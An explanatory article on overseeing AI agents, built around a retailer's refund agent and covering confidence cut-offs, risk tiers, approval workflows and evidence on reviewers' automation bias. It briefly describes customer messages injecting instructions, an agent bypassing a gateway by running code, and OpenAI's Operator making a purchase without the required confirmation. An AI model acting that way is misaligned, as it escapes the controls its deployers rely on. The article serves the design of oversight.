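| Cut-off | Automation rate | Error among all automated refunds | Error among refunds added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.0% | 2% |
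| 0.975 | 80% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 3.3% | 10% |
| none | 100% | 5.0% | 20% |

A review breaks even when 2.5% of refunds are wrong. The retailer should therefore lower the cut-off only as long as the error in the last column stays below 2.5%, which means stopping at 0.99. The 2,000 refunds scored between 0.975 and 0.99 are wrong 7% of the time, and paying them without review costs $14,400 more than reviewing them. A manager who reports only the average error of automated refunds, shown in the third column, will tend to automate too much. At a cut-off of 0.975, that average is exactly 2.5% because it includes thousands of very safe refunds with scores above 0.99.

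Small samples make these error rates uncertain, even when they contain no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. So if the retailer checks 300 refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The formula requires a rate below 0.1% for refunds with L = $5,000. To show this with the same confidence, the retailer needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake, or about 4,700 if it finds one.

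The people who check the sample also miss errors. If they find only eight in ten, the retailer needs about 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000. At $3.50 of an employee's time per case, checking them costs more than $13,000. The sample must also come from the group in question, since 3,000 correct refunds for phone cases are weak evidence about $5,000 refunds for furniture. For rare and expensive actions, a deployer often can't collect enough cases to justify a very high cut-off, so it is safer to review every action.

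### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee, even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. The deployer chooses a loss and α, the maximum average loss allowed. In the retailer's case, the loss could be 1 when the system pays a wrong refund without review, and 0 otherwise.

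With n labelled refunds, the retailer picks the lowest cut-off at which

(wrong refunds paid without review + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the next refund being wrong. With 999 past refunds and α = 1%, the cut-off may let through at most nine wrong ones. The chance that the next refund is wrong and is paid without review is then at most 1%.

The guarantee requires that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival would have been equally likely. For the retailer, this means future refunds must resemble past ones. A new type of fraud or a new version of the model would break this assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that the assumption may not hold in practice and develops a version for cases where it doesn't.

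The 1% is also an average over both the next case and the sample used to set the cut-off, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines gut growths in medical images, with the loss defined as the share of the growth the model misses. They set α at 10% and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. A retailer has only one sample and can't tell whether it was a lucky one.

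The loss in this example counts wrong automatic payments as a share of all refunds, including those held for review. Managers more often ask what share of the automated refunds are wrong, which the original method does not cover. Its proof holds only if the loss never rises when the cut-off becomes stricter, and this share can rise. If the agent pays 100 refunds, two of them wrong, and a stricter cut-off removes 20 correct ones, the error rate among the rest goes up from 2% to 2.5%.

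*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a guarantee for this case, with an extra margin of error. The margin is small when removing one case from the sample hardly moves the chosen cut-off, which is likely if the scores rank cases well. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows how the margin depends on the sample. If the retailer tries m cut-offs on n cases, the average loss may exceed α by an amount proportional to √(log(m)/n). Trying more cut-offs therefore adds little error, but halving the margin takes four times as many labelled cases.

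None of these guarantees covers the error rate close to the cut-off. In the table, a cut-off of 0.975 lets through 200 wrong refunds out of 10,000 (2%), so it would pass a conformal test at α = 2.5%. But the retailer would lose $7.20 on each refund scored between 0.975 and 0.99. The retailer can use expected cost to choose the cut-off and the conformal rule to limit total errors.

### Agents that take many steps

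If an agent takes 50 independent steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes all of them correctly only about 61% of the time. To reach 95%, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A confidence cut-off of 0.975 applied to each step separately would stop none of the 99% steps, even though nearly four in ten of those runs would contain a mistake.

Steps are seldom independent. An agent may notice a failed search and try again, or open the wrong customer's record and get everything after that wrong. Multiplying the scores of all the steps therefore gives a rough estimate at best. The product also shrinks with every step, so it may mostly reflect the number of steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests this by multiplying random numbers in place of the scores. The share of the signal that came from length alone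 differed between benchmarks. A deployer can run the same check on its own logs. The agents' scores were also far too high. With GPT-5.1, calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks.

Li and colleagues tested whether confidence scores can show early that a run will fail. They gave five open-weight models difficult research questions and asked for a confidence score at every step. Halfway through, the agents stated 77% confidence on average, but 31% of the runs went on to succeed. No measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, while stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. Early scores appear to predict poorly mainly because agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of the runs switched to a new line of search at least once, which made the earlier scores irrelevant.

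An early alarm can therefore create a lot of work for a deployer and provide little information. A cut-off of 0.9 at the halfway point flagged 96% of the runs that later failed. But only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so a reviewer would have done almost as well by picking runs at random. At the last step, the same cut-off flagged 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Halfway scores were more informative on command-line coding tasks, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, possibly because commands change files and an agent cannot abandon its earlier work so easily.

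Kaddour and colleagues found less support for late scores. On 100 programming tasks, checkers that saw the finished code put Gemini 3 Pro's chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded on only 22%. Their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58 for the three models, slightly below those of checkers that had seen only the task, though the differences were not statistically significant. During the work, confidence in Claude Opus 4.5 fell in 97% of runs, by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. The checkers could read the code but not run it, which may explain why plausible but faulty changes so often convinced them. Li and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could look for pages that confirmed their answers.

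A refund agent mostly reads records until it makes the payment. The retailer can therefore ask for the score just before the payment, when the agent has finished its research but has done nothing irreversible. If a run contains several payments, each one needs a check beforehand.

Training can improve the confidence scores an agent gives early in a run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained on whether whole runs succeeded in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. From the first step, the trained agent's scores could identify which tasks it would fail, but they were much less able to separate good from bad attempts at the same task. Such scores could help a deployer send difficult tasks to a person at the start. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead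 proposes leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate calibrator on records of its whole runs, including how its confidence changes from step to step. This requires labelled runs, each of which takes computing time and a person's judgement.

### Confidence and authority

An agent can be right about what a customer wants and still have no permission to act on it. Rabanser and colleagues recall that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. A higher confidence cut-off would not have prevented this if the agent had correctly identified the product.

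The documents behind a decision can also lack authority. Sarker proposes a separate test of whether the evidence comes from the right kind of source, applies in the right jurisdiction and is still in force. An agent might be 99.9% sure that a customer qualifies for a refund under a policy the retailer withdrew last month. More samples or a second model would probably give the same answer if based on the same policy. The retailer has to check permissions and the policy's date separately, and a failed check should stop the refund whatever the confidence score.

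## Sorting actions by the harm they can do

Many firms start by sorting actions by possible harm, and rely on an agent's confidence scores only after testing their calibration. A retailer launching its first refund agent, for example, has no past cases to check those scores against, but it already knows what each of the agent's tools can do. One looks up an order and changes nothing, while another deletes accounts and may destroy the only record of what a customer bought.

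Fraud is another reason to start with the action. A customer's message can contain instructions that mislead the agent, and the agent may then give a wrong payment a score of 0.99. The same message could mislead a language model that rates the risk of each request. AWS therefore advises deployers to rate risk with fixed rules, which can combine the type of action with facts about the request, such as its time and how often similar requests arrive. A language model may suggest a rating, but the fixed rules must check it.

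Confidence still matters within each class of action. Armesto and Kolb would require more confidence for more severe actions. The retailer's cost formula gives the same result, because a larger loss L raises the cut-off for p. Assigning an action to a class amounts to using one estimate of L for every case of that type.

### What makes an action harmful

Most schemes give a lot of weight to reversibility, since a reversible mistake leaves time for someone to notice it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) weights tools that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, twice as heavily as tools that make reversible changes and ten times as heavily as tools that only read internal data. A deployer can sometimes make an action safer by dividing it and having the agent do only part of it. Armesto and Kolb's examples include an agent that drafts a message without sending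 it and one that isolates a computer without deleting its data.

The money at stake in an action includes any later payments it affects. For example, changing bank details moves no money immediately, but every later refund goes to the new account.

Reading sensitive data can also cause harm. AWS's baseline lets agents read without approval, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) puts reading a database in the highest of three risk classes. Both can be right, because the same permission may cover both a single parcel's delivery date and every customer's payment history. Noyan recommends splitting such permissions by how sensitive the data are.

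Some actions affect what a person is entitled to. Closing an account can end a warranty, and refusing a refund can deny a customer money they are legally owed. A deployer that rates only its agent's tools would miss the second case, because an agent can refuse a refund without calling a tool.

Visibility outside the firm matters because a sent message is hard to take back. The customer can publish it or hold the retailer to a promise in it. AWS lists external communications, payments and data deletion among the operations that need stricter approval.

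Finally, one error can affect many people or systems. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 connected agents at a financial firm, when one trading agent failed, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it, while the other ten kept running. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that cause failures no single organisation's controls can address.

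Averaging these ratings can hide a serious risk. Deleting an account moves no money and affects one customer, so its average rating may be low even though the loss is permanent. Classifying each action by its worst rating is safer.

### Act, notify or approve

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. An automatic filter removes proposals that break a set policy before they reach a reviewer, so people spend their time on ambiguous cases.

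The middle tier helps only if somebody reads the notification in time. If the agent changes a delivery address by mistake, an employee can correct it before the parcel leaves but not after. AWS's security guidance is stricter than this scheme because it requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes. The refund agent could add a note to a customer's record by itself under the three tiers, but an employee would have to approve the note under AWS's guidance.

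OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* separates actions by whether they have side effects. It advises developers to pause an agent before cancellations, edits and other sensitive actions. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, and the software saves the agent's state and resumes from the same point after the decision. However, the sample code approves every pending action automatically, so if a retailer copied it unchanged, the agent would pause but nobody would review the action.

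OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lets deployers relax the approval requirement for high-risk actions as the agent proves reliable. AWS's tiers depend on an action's impact and reversibility, which don't change as the agent improves. After a year of correct $600 refunds, the retailer could drop the approval under OpenAI's guide, but under AWS's tiers it would have to keep it unless it reclassified the action.

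Approving individual tools works less well for an agent that operates a web page, because the same mouse click can open a menu or buy a product. For these agents, OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends keeping a person in the loop for high-impact actions and treating the page's content as untrusted. To identify high-impact actions, the deployer has to work out what each click will do.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. For longer tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can present a whole plan for approval before it starts. This reduces the number of approval prompts. People tend to stop reading these prompts, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them. The reviewer can also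 see how the steps in a plan fit together. If the agent later needs a step outside the approved plan, the deployer should hold that step for separate approval.

Anthropic also trains its models to ask when a user's intention is unclear. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Asking can catch ambiguities that a list of actions would miss, but it relies on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

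Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for firms that build agents on its platform: always allow, always ask, and an automatic mode in which the server runs, denies or pauses each call. These settings don't cover custom tools that run in the deployer's own application, so a retailer that wrote its own refund tool would have to build its own way to pause for approval. If nobody answers an approval request on Anthropic's platform, the call waits indefinitely, while AWS recommends a time limit and a fallback. OpenAI recommends denying the action if a review times out, though only in its guidance on cybersecurity work.

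### A score for impact and autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj replace the judgement about tiers with a formula, intended for financial firms:

risk score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score is the sum of the weights for each tool, capped at 20. The weights run from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible changes. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest.

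Suppose the refund agent has an impact of 6, an autonomy of 4 and five tools. It can read orders (0.5), save drafts (2.5), change bank details (2.5), pay refunds (5) and delete accounts (5). The tool score is 15.5 and the risk score is 20.6, which is in the middle tier. That score covers both reading an order and deleting an account, so the retailer can't use it to decide which of the two to hold for sign-off.

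The score also falls when people approve more actions. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 scores at most 14 if a person approves everything it does, which puts it in the lowest tier. If the retailer then removed the approvals because the agent was "low risk", the score would rise to at least 30 and the agent would enter the top tier. A deployer that uses the formula to decide on sign-off should therefore calculate the score as if no one approved the agent's actions.

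Capping the tool score at 20 keeps a harmless agent from ranking high just because it has many tools. One simulated agent had 60 read-only tools and still belonged in the lowest tier. But four tools that make irreversible changes also reach the cap, so the formula gives them no more weight than the 60 read-only tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrated the scheme only on their simulated agents, so they haven't shown whether higher scores go with larger losses. The scheme may help a bank decide which agents to examine first, but each agent's actions still need to be classified separately.

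### Cut-offs that rise with risk

Noyan tested a way to combine risk classes with confidence. Before an agent starts a task, a separate classifier reads the task description and estimates which of 15 permissions the task needs. The system grants a permission only if the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off, which is higher for riskier permissions. For example, the cut-offs might be 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones.

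The data were 600 synthetic task descriptions based on the written policy of an invented company with six departments. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six examples in its instructions.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions.

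| Classifier | Cut-offs (high/medium/low risk) | Tasks with every permission they needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8/0.8/0.8 | 73% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 79% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 84% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 86% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 90% | 0.697 |

Noyan recommends RoBERTa-large with the 0.8/0.6/0.4 setting, which left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. If the refund agent had the same rate, 210 of every 1,000 tasks would stop for an employee. At six minutes per task, employees would spend 21 hours on them.

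The results provide little evidence on whether cut-offs should vary by risk. Moving from a single cut-off of 0.5 to 0.7/0.5/0.3 raised the share of tasks with every permission from 78% to 79%, a difference of one task, and left precision almost unchanged. The better argument for varying the cut-offs is still that some mistakes do more harm than others. A fixed rule brought a clearer improvement. When Noyan simulated using a list of approved cases for sending external email, instead of leaving that permission to the classifier, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks lacking a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

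The study's most favourable result concerns unnecessary access. Noyan weighted the 15 permissions by risk and measured how much of the total the system withheld. Limits based on an employee's department withheld 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts permissions that a task needed and didn't get, so a system that withheld everything would score 100%. The study also used only legitimate tasks, so it did not test whether an attacker could obtain extra permissions by altering the task description.

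### Classifying the refund agent's actions

The table below applies the criteria to six actions. The rules are invented and use the retailer's earlier figures, with a review cost of $4 and a catch rate of 0.8.

| Action | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Act, but only on the customer's own orders | Changes nothing but reveals personal data |
| Draft a reply | Act | Nobody outside the firm sees it |
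| Refund under $50 | Act and notify if confidence is at least 0.90; otherwise approve | A mistake costs little |
| Refund over $500 | Approve | A mistake is expensive and attracts fraud |
| Change bank details | Approve after contacting the customer | Redirects later payments |
| Delete an account | Deactivate it, then approve the deletion | Nobody can restore a deleted account |

Access to orders needs a limit because an agent that can read any order could reveal one customer's address to another. Permission to draft a reply doesn't include permission to send it. The retailer might let the agent send routine delivery updates but require human sign-off for any message that admits fault or promises money.

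For a $50 loss, a review is worth its cost only if the agent is less than 90% likely to be right. The cut-off would be lower for smaller refunds, but a single figure is easier to check. The notification lets an employee look through the day's payments and spot a repeated fault.

At $500, the cut-off rises to 0.99. By the rule of three, an agent would need to handle about 300 large refunds without a mistake to support that cut-off, and a new agent has no such record. Between $50 and $500, the retailer can raise the cut-off with the amount, or keep its earlier rule and hold every refund of $200 or more.

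An employee can correct the bank details in the database later, but by then the money may have gone to a fraudster. The employee should therefore confirm the change by calling a phone number that the retailer already had on file, because a number supplied with the request could belong to the fraudster.

Deactivating an account gives the customer time to object and keeps the records until an employee approves their deletion. This waiting period needs a deadline and a second reviewer, because privacy law may require the retailer to delete the data on request.

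### Where tiers fail

A limit on single actions can't stop someone from splitting a large refund into small ones, like the ten $900 refunds under the $1,000 limit. The retailer should compare a cumulative limit with the total already paid plus the new refund. It should keep separate totals for each order, customer and bank account, because a fraudster with several customer accounts may use the same bank account for all of them. The payment system also has to update the totals before it accepts another request. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both read a total of $0 and issue refunds that together exceed the limit.

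Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful sequence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email. Either step may be routine, but together they can leak confidential data. Ordinary access control checks whether the agent may send email, but not what it read earlier. A reviewer who sees only the email also lacks this context, so AWS recommends including the agent's earlier steps in the approval request.

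Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each new action against the steps before it. One of their rules blocks a high-risk agent from any external action until the record contains a human approval. Another assigns a risk to each external message based on the most sensitive data the agent has read. If that data is rated 3 out of 4, the risk is 0.75. The software can apply these checks without rereading the whole history, because it needs to store only a few running values, such as the highest rating so far. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and co-author Khan are affiliated with the company Kyvvu.

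For the refund agent, a rule on sequences could put a hold on any refund sent to bank details that changed in the past 14 days, even if the refund is under $50. Armesto and Kolb also discuss separation of duties, where a person may draft or approve a payment but not do both in the same workflow. Finance uses dual authorisation of payments for similar reasons.

Noyan's results show why these rules should depend on what the agent actually does. He tested rules that removed one permission from a risky pair before a task began, in a setting where the classifier had failed and agents held every permission their department allowed. The rules blocked 31% of legitimate tasks in the data department and 22% in the security department. Of the 57 tasks blocked across the company, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. A rule that applied only when an agent tried to use the second permission should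 have let those 56 through, although Noyan did not test this.

The weakest limits exist only in the agent's instructions. A prompt that forbids refunds over $50 makes them less likely, but the agent may misread it or follow a customer's message instead, so the software around the model has to enforce the limit. Anthropic's Claude Code applies rules that deny an action even when the user has switched off permission prompts. AWS enforces its tiers at the gateway.

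A gateway works only if every action passes through it. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent that can write and run code could bypass the check by calling a tool directly. The retailer should therefore give the agent its own login to the payment system, and set that system to reject any refund above the agent's limit that lacks a recorded approval. The agent must not be able to create or edit those approvals.

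## Whether human reviewers catch errors

The retailer's cut-off of 0.975 for a $200 refund is based on the assumption that an employee stops eight in ten wrong refunds. In experiments, reviewers often catch a much smaller share of errors, and sometimes their involvement makes decisions worse.

The share of flagged errors that reviewers correct can matter as much as the quality of the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags likely errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, for staff to correct. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases when staff corrected 60% of the real errors among them, and 21 did when staff corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% made the same difference.

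### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, separates errors of omission from errors of commission. For example, an employee makes an error of omission when they overlook a forged receipt because the agent raised no alert, and an error of commission when they approve a refund that the delivery record contradicts.

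Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product.

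Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions. Those who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected. Sceptics changed more entries that were already right, but they were more accurate overall. In the retailer's terms, a sceptical reviewer has a higher catch rate d and a higher rate of wrongful blocks f.

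Approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them, is caused by too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A refund prompt has the same fault if it shows the amount but not that the customer has already received a replacement.

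A long run of approvals is a poor reason to stop requiring sign-off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. A more accurate agent can also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a better system can lead to worse combined results.

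Reviewers can also lose the skill they need, or never acquire it. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that AI agents in call centres now do much of the work that junior employees used to learn from. Only the complex cases still reach employees, who have had less practice to prepare for them.

Even a skilled reviewer needs enough time and the authority to refuse. A retailer can accidentally penalise refusals. If it rates employees on refunds cleared per hour and asks for a written explanation only when they refuse one, approving everything is the easiest way to get a good rating.

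### Experiments with professional reviewers

Training doesn't remove the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

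Physicians given faulty AI advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Half of the advice given to the first group was still sound, so the harm on the faulty cases was probably larger than the average suggests. But the trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone or how much the training helped.

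The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

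Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as readily as the others followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men.

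Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers often overrode the generic model, but its discrimination still affected the outcome. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

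Reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at a single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI that preferred certain racial groups. Participants picked three of five candidates, and the four qualified ones had equal credentials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. People followed 90% of the biased recommendations, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Choosing any one of the qualified candidates was defensible, so the bias appears only across many choices. Sign-off on each case won't reveal this kind of error, so a deployer has to look for it by comparing outcomes between groups.

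### When a person improves the result

A review helps most when the person is better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people beat the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI beat people (g = −0.54).

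In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Since the combination did worse than the AI alone, the people must have changed more right answers than wrong ones. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

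The AI in these experiments dates from before mid-2023, so the results are now a historical baseline. If the pattern still holds, a person's approval will more often do harm as AI overtakes people at more tasks. But most of the experiments scored overall performance, and a retailer may reasonably accept a few wrongly blocked refunds to stop one mistaken $5,000 refund, even if overall performance falls. In over 95% of the systems, the person also made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about dividing the task between the person and the AI.

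On average, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference in those experiments. A later trial had more success with warnings on individual cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method needs models that don't all make the same mistake, and Kaddour and colleagues' results on shared wrong predictions give some reason to doubt that this condition holds.

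### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably oversee these systems. Police in London accepted wrong matches from a facial-recognition system, judging its matches to be right three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode good recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

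Green argues that the policies themselves cause harm, because promising a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame to the people doing the checking. When Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the vendors and the department's leaders more responsible, since they chose to use the system.

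Green adds that even a perfect reviewer can't fix a system with the wrong purpose. For example, if the retailer's policy denies customers money they are legally owed, an employee who checks refusals against that policy will approve every refusal.

One reply is that these failures come from vague jobs and that reviewers do better with narrow ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for specifying the main risk and what each person may do about it. In its hiring example, the risk is that speech transcription makes more errors for some applicants, which distorts their evaluation. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. Those overseeing the whole system can stop the evaluation module, and compliance staff can also propose fixes. Looking for a known transcription fault is easier than judging whether a hiring score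 is right, but the framework is a design and doesn't show how many faults people would catch.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Green cites studies in which doing this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. He also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

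Green's position leaves room for this reply. He says that how far improved oversight can help is an open empirical question, and he wants agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. He would also require public approval of the agency's case for using the system. Among private deployers, his argument is strongest against a retailer that adds human sign-off to an unreliable agent and never counts how many actions the reviewer blocks.

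### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans fits Anthropic's interpretation, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

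An approval rate depends on the quality of both the agent's work and the review. In an invented example, two employees each review 1,000 refunds and approve 97% of them.

| | Wrong refunds proposed | Wrong refunds stopped | Right refunds blocked | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful employee | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor agent, careless employee | 200 | 6 | 24 | 194 |

The careless employee rejects 3% of refunds at random. A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell the two apart.

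The rate is more useful if the retailer knows how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 5% of proposed refunds are wrong and the employee rejects 3% of all refunds. The employee catches at most 60% of the errors, and possibly far fewer, because some rejections may be mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises combining correction rates with a close look at individual cases, because a high rate doesn't prove that oversight is good.

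Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

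Anthropic published these results while making the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The comparison also does not include how often the testers or the checker wrongly blocked actions. It is still good evidence that an approval prompt can fail almost completely as a safeguard, and that it becomes less effective with repetition. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

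### Measuring a checkpoint

Planted errors give the most direct estimate of d. The retailer adds fake incorrect refunds to the review queue and blocks their payment in the software, so a missed one costs nothing. Employees should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because obvious ones would make the catch rate look too high. The retailer should also spread them over the working day, because the testers' performance fell so sharply.

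Planting too many errors can distort the result, since an employee who finds one every few minutes will look harder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this extra attention as a benefit and recommends planting errors partly to give reviewers practice. It also recommends occasionally testing reviewers without the machine, which would reveal any loss of skill.

The retailer should also plant valid claims that the agent proposes to refuse, because a test containing only wrong payments would miss reviewers who approve refusals carelessly. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes hiring managers who weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

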